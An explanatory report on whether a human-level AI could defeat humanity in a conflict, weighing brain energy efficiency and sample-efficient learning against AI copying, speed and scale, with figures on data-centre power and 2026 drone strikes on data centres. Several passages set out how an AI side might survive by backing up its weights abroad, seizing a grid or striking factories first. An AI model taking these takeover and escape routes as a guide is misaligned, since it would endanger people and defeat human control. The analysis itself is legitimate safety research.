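# Would a human-level AI win a conflict with humans? Energy, learning, bodies and evolution against copying, speed and growth

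## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Whether humanity could win a fight against artificial intelligence is an old question in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the writing on it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or institution. The outcome is harder to predict for an AI of roughly human ability, because people still have advantages over machines. They use little energy to think, learn from few examples, move and repair themselves, and are born with the results of a very long evolution.

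Would those biological advantages decide the outcome? An advantage decides a conflict only if the side that has it would have lost without it. A brain might run on a thousandth of the power its rival needs, but that efficiency would not decide the conflict if neither side were short of power.

### Human level, conflict and prevailing

A human-level AI is about as capable as a typical person at most intellectual work, and it need not have a body. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind of how AI might develop past that point, uses nearly the same standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This standard is closer to a minimum than to a match at every task. The paper warns that current models already exceed people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality,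 so the first system to reach human level overall will be superhuman at many things.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal, and that definition works well enough for conflict here. The AI side might be a single agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a company or government of different AIs. Goldstein mostly asks whether the two sides would fight at all, given that war destroys resources that a bargain would save. What follows assumes that they do fight.

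Goldstein also limits the discussion to AI with "human-level power". Much weaker systems pose little risk, and much stronger ones make strategy as irrelevant as it is between people and an ant-hill. Human biology could affect the outcome only between these extremes. But AIs with human-level ability can easily have more than human-level power. A million AIs, each no cleverer than an office worker, have a good deal more power than one human.

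One side prevails if it can kill, subjugate or forcibly contain the other. Causing harm, however great, is not enough, and a war can end with neither side prevailing. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with a scenario in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies. People run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate when that dependence might end. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calls AI systems "self-sufficient" if they, with their mines, factories and robots, could keep growing their own population without human labour, and treats this as a requirement for driving humanity extinct. Subjugating humanity requires less, because a conquered population could keep running the power plants.

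### Compute, training and copies

Comparisons between brains and computers need a common unit, usually the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP measures a quantity of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of national competition over AI, compares the two to a stock and a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or a quadrillion operations per second, performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. Some authors write the rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the quantity, so readers may need to check which one a figure refers to.

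Language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a US government commission on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model might handle as "un", "believe" and "able". A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word book is roughly 120,000 tokens.

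Training builds a model from examples by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Inference is the running of the finished model, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. A model can still adapt to what it has just seen, for instance by following the rules of a new game that a user has typed in, which researchers call in-context learning. Training takes a one-time total of FLOP, while inference takes a certain number of FLOP/s for as long as the model runs.

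A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Two copies share the same weights and differ only in what each has taken in since it started. A copy that works fast and never sleeps may do the work of several people, while one that often gets stuck may do less than one person's. The unit of AI labour is therefore the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount of AI activity that does as much as one person on the tasks the AI can do.

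### Four claims for the human side

The first claim is that a brain uses far less power than the computers that run AI models of comparable ability. People also have greater sample efficiency, meaning that they need less experience to reach a given level of skill. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have logged millions. Humans also have embodiment, a body that can sense, move and act in the physical world, whereas an AI has to obtain machines for that. Finally, evolution gives humans inherited priors, the expectations and skills that a learner has before its own experience begins.

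No single work seems to combine energy, learning, bodies and evolution into an argument that humans would win. The separate arguments come from people who were mostly writing about other questions. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, distinguishes energy efficiency (operations per joule) from efficiency in space, speed and learning, but its subject is how soon human-level AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve. NYU Tandon's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports Julian Togelius's finding that people learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model.

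*Moravec's paradox*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, makes an argument that bears on both learning and evolution. It attributes differences in performance to compute, data and algorithms. Frontier systems use at least as much compute as the brain and much more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman, so the brain's algorithms must be better. This inference holds only for tasks where AI still performs worse than people, and the range of such tasks has been shrinking.

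The paradox in Epoch AI's title concerns bodies. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes its classic statement, that it is fairly easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In the debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee adds that human bodies are more durable than robots. With the right inputs, a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days.

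*The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) has the title that comes closest to a full statement of the case for human victory, but the paper is about ethics. Stewart argues that the central nervous system lets humans feel pain and love, and that only beings who feel can develop sound ethical systems and so deserve to lead. Stewart also accepts that AI may surpass people on almost every measure of capability, which counts against a human victory in war. This report therefore reconstructs the case for human victory, and none of these writers is responsible for its conclusion.

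### Six advantages on the digital side

AI has a ready-made list. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI advantages*, which Kaj Sotala wrote, covers factors that might favour AIs "in case there was ever a conflict", among them easy copying and the possibility of building minds with no self-interest, which would cooperate perfectly. *From AGI to ASI* has a newer and tighter list. Genewein and colleagues were not writing about war, but their six advantages carry over to it without much strain:

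- Input and output speed. Present language models can take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing speed. More compute speeds up an AI's reasoning, either by running each step faster or by running more steps side by side.
- Memory. Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's systems have already shown that they can memorise large parts of the internet.
- Independence from particular hardware. An AI can move to another computer, perhaps even while it is running, or spread its parts over several machines.
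- Exact copying. The copy includes the memory state as well as the program, so it is possible to back up an AI, halt it, restart it or multiply it as needed.
- Shared experience. AIs can store, replay and exchange records of what they have seen and done, and identical ones can pool the learning signal itself.

The last two matter most for a conflict, and *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, explains why they go together. In an analog machine, knowledge is lost with the hardware unless a younger machine learns to mimic the older one, which is slow and difficult. Thousands of identical digital agents can instead study different datasets and average the changes to their weights, so that each benefits from what all of them learned. When a pilot dies, years of training are lost, but when a server is destroyed, the AI side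 loses some hardware and whatever that copy had learned since the last backup.

Pooling experience has a limit, though. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's experience can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, because the learner does not see what its own actions would have caused.

They also hold that all six advantages grow with more compute. Faster computers help people too, but help AIs disproportionately.

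Genewein and colleagues also concede that digital systems have some disadvantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy, and digital systems have to convert signals between analog and digital whenever they interact with the physical world. The most interesting concession is an argument they report from Neil Lawrence. He argues that because humans can process a great deal internally but communicate very slowly, they have to build deep models of the world and of one another, with layers of abstraction, in order to plan and be understood. A machine with fast input and output doesn't need to do this and may never learn to. Genewein and colleagues answer that AI models trained on human data seem to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but leave open whether that is enough.

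These brief concessions address the claims that humans have the advantage in energy and bodies, and come close to addressing the one about learning. The paper also leaves out forecasts about general robotics, while acknowledging that how AI acts on the world will matter greatly. Its list is therefore good evidence about a contest of intellect between AI and humans, but little evidence about which side would control physical territory.

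### Efficiency and total power

*Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ridicules the expectation that an advantage on one side must come with a matching weakness. It imagines a dodo film industry, which would have given the human invaders of Mauritius some flaw to offset their guns. The real invaders had no such flaw. This story proves little about human-level AI, because "human-level" rules out a gap like the one between people and dodos, and the page is about AIs that think ten thousand times faster than a person. The page's other comparison is more relevant, since an army with machine guns usually beats an army without them even though the soldiers on both sides are equally clever.

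Most of the human claims are about efficiency, which is output per unit of resource. Power in a conflict is efficiency times the resources a side commands:

power = efficiency × resources

In a hypothetical example, one side completes 100 tasks per unit of energy and has 1 unit, so it completes 100 tasks. The other side is 100 times less efficient, completing 1 task per unit, but it has 1,000 units, so it completes 1,000 tasks, ten times as many. The more efficient side completes more tasks only if the other has less than 100 times as much energy.

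One reader made much the same objection to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a LessWrong post that argues from the brain's energy efficiency. The reader wrote that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, and that the vast majority of the energy humans produce does not go into running human brains. The same reasoning applies at any level of ability, because a civilisation with power to spare gains little from a brain that uses less of it.

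A side's output depends on both its efficiency and the resources it actually commands, which its rival can reduce. Suppose the more efficient side cuts its rival's supply from 1,000 units to 50. The rival now completes 50 tasks against 100 and is losing, though neither side's efficiency has changed. Efficiency matters most to a side whose supply is restricted, and the supply of an AI that gets its electricity from a human-operated grid is easier to restrict than its peacetime resources suggest.

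The same arithmetic applies to learning, except that copies can share the practice. If an AI needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, and 10,000 copies split the practice and pool the results, each copy does a tenth as much as the person did. This works only if the copies can practise in parallel. When something new happens and there is only an hour to respond, whoever can learn from less practice has the advantage.

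One kind of output cannot always replace another. For example, a severed cable needs physical repair, however many excellent plans are available. Thinking, learning and physical work need separate estimates because a large surplus in one may be useless without enough of another.

To judge the whole question, we therefore have to start by measuring each human advantage in units that can be multiplied. We then need to estimate the number of copies, which depends on hardware overhang, a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AIs already exist when the first one is developed. In that situation, AIs no cleverer than people might rival humanity by numbers alone. We also need to estimate how long the AI would stay at human level. This depends on the speed of takeoff, the rise from human level to far above it, which depends partly on the growth of effective compute, or computing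 power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Only then is it worth asking, for a particular conflict, who holds the power stations, chips, robots and weapons on the first day, and how long the fighting lasts.

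## Energy: what each side spends on thinking and where it gets the power

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A single top-end AI chip now draws 1,000 watts or more, and a large data centre houses many thousands of them. The brain uses far less power, but a watt measures only how fast something uses energy (one joule per second), not how much thinking it does with that energy. A fair comparison needs a unit of thinking. An arithmetic operation, a word and a day's work are all reasonable choices, and which side is ahead depends on the unit chosen.

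### Energy per operation

Engineers can look up how many operations a chip performs per joule, but to estimate the same figure for a brain they must first decide what counts as an operation. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* summarises Joseph Carlsmith's work on this problem, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. His preferred method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for modelling each signal, so modelling the whole brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

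Other methods give much wider ranges. Scaling up from computer models of the retina, for example, gives anything from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at any mental task, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that this would take more than 10^21. He compares the exercise to working out how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, when a better design might need far fewer.

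*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Dividing by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. Nvidia's B200 chip comes close to the bottom of that range, with a peak of about 4 × 10^13 when it works with very low-precision numbers. Real workloads fall well short of the peak because chips are idle while they wait for data, and memory, networking and cooling also use energy. Sharma therefore takes 10^12 operations per joule as a realistic figure for 2026, which leaves the brain roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient. The newest chips have not obviously narrowed the gap. Nvidia's R200, the successor to the B200, draws about twice the power, and its peak operations per joule are no higher.

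At 10^12 operations per joule, a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s needs 1 kilowatt, which is 50 times what a brain uses but less than most electric kettles use. At 10^17 FLOP/s it needs 100 kilowatts, and at 10^21 a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. If a human-level AI required 10^21 FLOP/s, energy might well decide a conflict, because each AI would need its own power station.

The size of the gap also depends on how operations are counted. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) counted each signal at a synapse as one operation and got 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Sharma's figure is 14 to 140 times higher, though both assume the brain runs on 20 watts. Most of the 170 AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey fell short of this lower estimate, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reached or passed it, and on current trends the gap could close within a decade.

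The same freedom in counting led to a much more dramatic claim in 2015, when the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the storage and processing ability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. Krauss estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10^12 times more efficient to match it. With efficiency doubling every three years, that would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years.

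Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, tried to work out what model of the brain the 10-terawatt figure could be based on. The average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of what a brain does. Sandberg also noted that graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, and speech recognition, though a small part of what a brain does, is surely more than a hundred-billionth of it. Computers' energy efficiency had also been doubling about every 1.6 years, rather than every three.

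At Sharma's figure for 2026, those 4 × 10^20 operations per second would take 400 megawatts, which is 25,000 times less than Krauss's estimate. Better chips explain only a factor of about 40. The rest comes from starting with a good graphics chip instead of the average computer, which Krauss could have done in 2015. Sandberg says that, in general, this kind of calculation "will give you any answer you want".

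Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, avoids the counting problem by comparing two players of the same game. A 2016 version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used about 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. At 100 watts per processor and 250 per graphics chip, they would draw about 164,000 watts, more than 8,000 times as much as a human opponent's brain. Wu lists this energy use among the physical limits that would slow an AI trying to seize power and give its competitors time to catch up. Wu is writing about rival AIs, but human defenders could use that time just as well.

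AlphaGo is an odd example to choose, though, because it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Electricity wasn't limited at the match, so the efficiency of Lee's 20-watt brain gave him no advantage.

### Energy per word

Brains and language models both produce language, so their energy use can be compared per word without relying on a theory of neurons. People speak about 200 words a minute, and a brain running at 20 watts uses 1,200 joules in that time. Olin-Ammentorp therefore estimated that humans use 6 joules per word. He compared this with public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, allowing two tokens per word, which favors the humans because English averages nearer 1.3. The models used clearly less energy per word than people speaking.

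A separate estimate supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a token takes 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, depending on model size, and adopts 0.0005 as a middle value. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the middle value is 1.8 joules per token, or about 2.4 joules per word. At the top of the range, a word takes 9.6 joules, and the human uses less energy.

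Olin-Ammentorp is frank about the main weakness of the comparison, which is that the low figures for AI depend on batching. To produce one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and moving all that data takes a lot of energy. If the chip is serving many users, it can fetch the weights once and use them for everyone. The energy per token is then roughly

energy per token = m + k/b

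where k is the energy for fetching the weights, b is the number of requests in the batch, and m is the energy each request needs for itself. Take a made-up case with k = 100 joules and m = 1 joule. One user alone costs 101 joules per token. A hundred users together cost 2 joules each.

The brain needs no batching because its memory and processing are in the same place. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the AI chip with the most memory in the survey holds 0.288 terabytes. Batching also makes each user wait longer for the next token.

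In a conflict, then, the energy an AI uses per word depends on where it is running. A thousand copies of one model in one data centre share the same weights, so they automatically use less energy per word. A single copy in a robot, or on a few stolen chips, uses much closer to the full energy needed to fetch the weights for each word.

The other common complaint is that the calculation counts all of the brain's energy use as energy for speech, although the brain is also keeping the speaker upright, breathing and watching the room. Olin-Ammentorp replies that these activities aren't optional, so their energy should be counted. That seems right for a person who has been hired to talk. A worse problem is that the amount of thought behind each word varies. An AI model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a question, and a person may think for an hour before giving a one-word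 answer.

### Energy per day of work

A commander or an employer wants finished work. The energy an AI needs to replace a person for an eight-hour day depends on how many tokens it uses, and there are two very different estimates of that number. The lower estimate, 240,000 tokens, treats a person's stream of thought as if it were text, at about 500 tokens a minute. The higher, 0.8 to 8 million tokens, counts what an AI model uses to finish tasks that would fill a person's day, including rereading files, reasoning at length and trying approaches that fail. (The section on hardware overhang derives both.) The lower estimate would suit an AI that thought as efficiently as a person does, while the higher one is closer to how AI agents work now.

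A brain running at 20 watts uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day. Each energy total in the table is a token count multiplied by the low, middle or high figure for energy per token from Litowitz and colleagues.

| Tokens per working day | At 0.0001 Wh per token | At 0.0005 Wh per token | At 0.002 Wh per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 24 Wh | 120 Wh | 480 Wh |
| 800,000 | 80 Wh | 400 Wh | 1,600 Wh |
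| 8,000,000 | 800 Wh | 4,000 Wh | 16,000 Wh |

With the middle figure, the AI uses somewhat less energy than the brain on the lower count and 2.5 to 25 times as much on the higher count. In the table's worst case, it uses 100 times as much.

Even the worst-case estimate may be too low for current agents, because energy per token is not constant. A model stores data about every earlier token and reads it back to produce each new one, so tokens late in a long job take more energy than tokens early in a short chat. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula for this effect to measurements of 13 models. It reports that a request from an AI agent, with its very long input, took 13 times as much energy as an ordinary request. Saving and reusing the early part of the input reduced that to 4.8 times.

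If the full 13-fold penalty applied to the 4,000 watt-hours in the middle column, the working day would use 52 kilowatt-hours. That would cost about $4 at the 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Litowitz and colleagues give for American industry.

### What to include

The human figure so far counts only the brain, for eight hours a day. But a brain cannot work without a body, and the body uses about 100 watts day and night. That makes 2,400 watt-hours per day, fifteen times the figure for eight hours of brain use. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the brain's energy use as remarkably stable whatever it is doing, so a person can't save much energy by thinking less, whereas a data centre can switch off chips it doesn't need.

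Counting the whole body, a human uses more energy in a day than an AI does on a day of 800,000 tokens at the middle figure, but less than on a day of 8 million. The comparison is slightly unfair to the human, because the body's extra 80 watts also power hands and legs. An AI would need machines for physical work, and the section on bodies covers the energy they use.

The human side looks even less efficient once food production is included. Crops store perhaps 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while a solar panel turns about a fifth of it into electricity. Tractors, fertiliser plants, lorries and refrigerators then use several more units of energy for each unit that somebody eats. The AI side has overheads too. A power station that burns gas or coal loses around half of the fuel's energy as heat. Cooling and power conversion in the data centre add another 20 to 50%, going by Sharma's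 figures. All of these overheads matter to a side that has to produce its own supplies.

The brain's energy advantage looks largest in training. Toyoizumi and colleagues say that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI for a lifetime of learning and adaptation. Olin-Ammentorp calculated that 25 years of human life, counting the whole body, take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. That is about 22 megawatt-hours. Training a frontier model may take tens of gigawatt-hours. At 50 gigawatt-hours, one training run would use as much energy as the bodies of about 2,300 people use by age 25.

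But raising a million human workers takes 22 terawatt-hours, while a million copies of a model need only a single training run of 0.05 terawatt-hours (50 gigawatt-hours). That run is also small compared with the energy spent using models. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, 50 gigawatt-hours is enough for 10^14 tokens. By one estimate that Litowitz and colleagues cite, the world was already using 10^13 to 10^14 tokens a day in 2025, so the training run takes as much energy as one to ten days of that use.

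In a 2026 remark that *The Human Moat*, a critical blog post, quotes in full, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He counted 20 years of food and, before that, the evolution and learning of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer one question, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

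The part about evolution has a good reply, which the blog post credits to Google's Gemini model. Language models learned from text that those same 100 billion people produced, so if the energy those people used counts toward the human total, it must also count toward the AI total, and it cancels out.

A simpler reason to leave evolution out of the comparison is that its energy was spent before the conflict began. The same is true of any upbringing or training run completed by then. The comparison should count the energy each side must find while it fights, including the energy to replace what it loses. That should cover the whole body and the food supply for humans, and the chips, cooling and power supply for the AI. Upbringing would also count in a war that lasted for decades, as would training if the AI side had to train a new model during the war.

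### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that humans have a lasting advantage if no machine can ever beat the brain's efficiency. Jacob Cannell makes the most detailed case for this in *Brain Efficiency*.

Cannell begins with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Cannell argues that reliable switches need more energy than this, because a switch working at Landauer's limit gives the wrong answer half the time. Wires also need more energy, since Cannell treats them as long chains of tiny switches that each use some.

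Cannell then estimates the minimum power a brain needs. Sending signals along all of its wiring, at about 10 bits a second, would take 0.1 to 1 watt. The synapses would take about as much again, if the stronger ones do the equivalent of multiplying 8-bit numbers. On Cannell's figures the brain uses around 10 watts, which is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for any device of its size doing the same operations. Cannell puts graphics chips within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits, so they don't have much room to improve either.

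Computer chips switch about a million times faster than neurons. Cannell thinks the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. An AI built like a brain could think much faster than a person only by using much more power. It could run at the brain's top speed of about 1,000 cycles a second on 10 watts, but it would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster.

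The argument is weak where it assumes that a mind needs "the same operations" as the brain. Cannell shows that the brain uses little energy for its operations, but not that a mind needs all of them. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items. A computer does it in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour, with billions of neurons firing the whole time. Even if each firing uses little energy, the person wastes nearly all of it.

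Sandberg's estimates of the brain's efficiency vary widely depending on which operations thinking requires, and nobody knows that yet. In one simple model of neurons, each firing destroys about one bit of information. If those bits were all that mattered, the brain would use 11 orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's limit. If every synapse needs a detailed simulation of its electrical behaviour, the brain is already close to the limit. The energy per word suggests that, for language at least, AI models work without many of the brain's operations.

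One could also grant Cannell's whole argument and still doubt that it matters. An AI that used 100 times as much power as a brain would draw 2 kilowatts, which costs about 15 cents an hour at American industrial prices. At 1,000 times, the electricity would cost $1.50 an hour. At 10,000 times, the AI would draw 200 kilowatts and cost $15 an hour, which is no longer trivial but is still less than most skilled workers earn in rich countries. A company would pay that for a good engineer, and an army certainly would.

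In peacetime this reply seems right, but it fails for a side that cannot buy more power.

### How much energy each side has

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency figures that Sharma cites. That is an average of 47 gigawatts. The bodies of 8.1 billion people use about 810 gigawatts from food, of which their brains use about 160. Data centres therefore used 6% as much power as human bodies, or 29% as much as human brains.

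Most of that electricity went on things other than AI, such as video streaming and business software. Sharma guesses that AI accounted for 5 to 30% of the computing, which would mean it used 2 to 14 gigawatts in 2024, at most a tenth of what human brains used. Data centres may use 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts, and AI's share is rising.

So humans, at least for now, spend more total energy on thinking and get more operations per joule. But their energy is much harder to redirect to a conflict, because the total includes infants, people who are asleep, and everyone whose work keeps the rest alive. An AI that controlled a data centre could use nearly all of the centre's electricity for the conflict.

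The AI side also has more room to increase its energy use. Data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and Litowitz and colleagues put AI's share of American electricity at 1.6%. They concluded that the shortage in 2024 was in installed hardware, not energy. An AI that gained control of a whole national grid would run out of chips long before it ran out of power.

The size of the efficiency gap matters here, though it didn't for prices. All 47 gigawatts would run about 23.5 million minds at 2 kilowatts each, or 235,000 at 200 kilowatts each. Either population would be large enough to be dangerous, but cutting the supply by 99% would leave 235,000 of the efficient minds and only 2,350 of the inefficient ones.

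### What happens when supplies fail

A person can live for weeks without food, though only for days without water. Food is also easy to store and carry. A kilogram of dry rice contains about 4.2 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a human body for 42 hours. The same amount of energy, supplied as electricity, would run a 1-kilowatt AI chip for about four hours.

A data centre that loses its grid connection switches to batteries, which usually last for minutes, and then to diesel generators, which run until the fuel runs out. If the cooling fails, operators have to shut the machines down within minutes or the heat will destroy them. So in a sudden crisis, human minds keep working much longer than artificial ones.

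An AI can survive a much longer loss of power than a person can survive without food. Its weights stay on the disk when it stops, so it can restart a month or a year later without losing anything it has learned, while a person would have starved. A blackout gives the human side time, but to win, somebody has to use that time to reach the building and remove or destroy the hardware.

Losing the supply of new chips would hurt the AI side slowly. Litowitz and colleagues cite a failure about every 10 hours in a training cluster of 3,000 chips, or one failure per chip every 3.4 years. If every failure destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, three quarters of the chips would still be working after one year, but only about 5% after ten.

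This is a rough guide, because a restart fixes many failures and chips that only run models may last longer than chips in a training cluster. But pumps, fans and electrical transformers break too, and one broken pump can stop hundreds of working chips. Wu also argues that AI needs human maintenance, using water cooling as the example. An AI that could not make or repair its own equipment would have a few years to win or find people willing to work for it.

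The human side also depends on machines. Cities use electricity to pump and treat water, warehouses use it to keep food cold, and farms rely on factories for fertiliser, fuel and spare parts. Switching off a country's whole grid to stop an AI would endanger people there within days, and a long blackout could kill a great many of them. Subsistence farmers with their own wells would manage best, but other people build the drones and run the armies.

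Much therefore depends on whether humans can cut power to the data centres while keeping it on for everyone else. If humans control the switches, they can do this in an afternoon. If the AI controls the grid, or has its own generators and enough fuel, it could black out the cities and keep running. Dependence on electricity would then be a disadvantage for the humans.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

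Two wars in 2026 have tested how well data centres survive direct attack. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Six months later, AWS said that it could not recover the data held only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

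After Russia struck Ukrainian data centres, Ukraine attacked Russian ones in October. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) lists the attacks. On 8 October, drones hit a data centre in Sasovo that belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and held two of its three supercomputers. They hit a second Yandex site in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. Attacks followed on a data centre for Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, on 14 October and one for the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

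Yandex lost three of its six data centres in four days, after rehearsing for the loss of one. This disrupted banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and AI chatbots, and some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) also lists airport websites and glucose monitors among the affected services. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years.

Fortune describes data centres as softer targets than oil refineries, because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to the servers or to the power and cooling equipment around them. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centres are vulnerable because they are large, stay in one place and have systems that depend on one another. Martin adds that Yandex's supercomputers ran on American-designed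 Nvidia chips, which Russia cannot easily replace.

This is encouraging for the human side, but the companies that were hit relied on the state for air defence, and Russia did not have enough to cover such a large country. An AI with its own defences, or an army on its side, might protect its sites better. The attackers also needed factories, fuel and communications to launch their drones, and an AI would presumably attack those first.

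Backups made a large difference in both wars. AWS said most of its affected customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. DIESL reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia was left more exposed because its own policies and Western sanctions concentrated its systems at home. An AI could similarly protect its weights by keeping copies in many countries.

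The AI could not back up the chips it runs on, so after an attack the surviving copies would have to share whatever computers remained. Each extra site would need its own electricity, cooling and repairs, often supplied by people who could shut the site down.

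## Learning: how much experience each side needs

Experience, like energy, can run short in a conflict. An army facing a new weapon may see it used only a few times before it has to respond, and more electricity will not provide more examples.

"Learning" can mean three things, though, and an AI can be bad at one and good at another. The first is building a mind from scratch, which an infant does over years and an AI company does in a training run. The second is adapting to an unfamiliar situation as it unfolds. The third is retaining what one has learned for weeks or months afterward.

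### Building a mind from scratch

Measured in words, children need far less experience than language models. BabyLM, a research contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, allows at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times the BabyLM limit.

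The two learners end up with different skills, however. A 13-year-old speaks one or two languages and has a teenager's general knowledge. Llama 3 can write computer programs and answer questions about tax law in several languages, and much of its training data went toward that breadth. Models with a narrower goal need less data. BabyLM's organisers reported that, on tests mostly of grammar and simple language understanding, the best entries of 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words. But nobody has trained a model to the general competence of a 13-year-old on 100 million words.

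Measured in raw data, a person needs more experience than a language model. An eye sends the brain very roughly 10 million bits a second. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so one eye would send about 6 × 10^15 bits over that period. A token takes about 16 bits to store, so Llama 3's 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens come to 2.4 × 10^14 bits. On this count, the person received about 25 times as much data as the model, or about 17 times as much after allowing for eight hours of sleep a night.

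Mixing bits and bytes is an easy mistake in this comparison. A byte is eight bits, so Llama 3's training data can also be given as 3 × 10^13 bytes. Dividing the person's 6 × 10^15 bits by that number would give a ratio of 200 instead of the correct 25. Using bytes for the person and bits for Llama 3 would give a ratio of about 3.

So a person needs 110,000 times less data than the model if we count words, or 25 times more if we count sensory input. The sensory count seems more misleading, because most of what an eye sends is repetition. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 600 million bits and learns almost nothing. Children born blind also grow up to speak and reason as well as anyone else, so most of those bits can't be necessary. The word count leaves out useful data, since a child often hears "dog" while looking at one. Neither total includes what a child inherits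 from evolution. But for language and book learning, the word count is probably the better guide, and by that count humans have a very large lead.

Humans' advantage in learning from little experience may not be permanent. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small model that solved 44% of the public test puzzles after training from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training ones, and the model scored only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that another model trained from scratch, also tiny by current standards, has since reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2.

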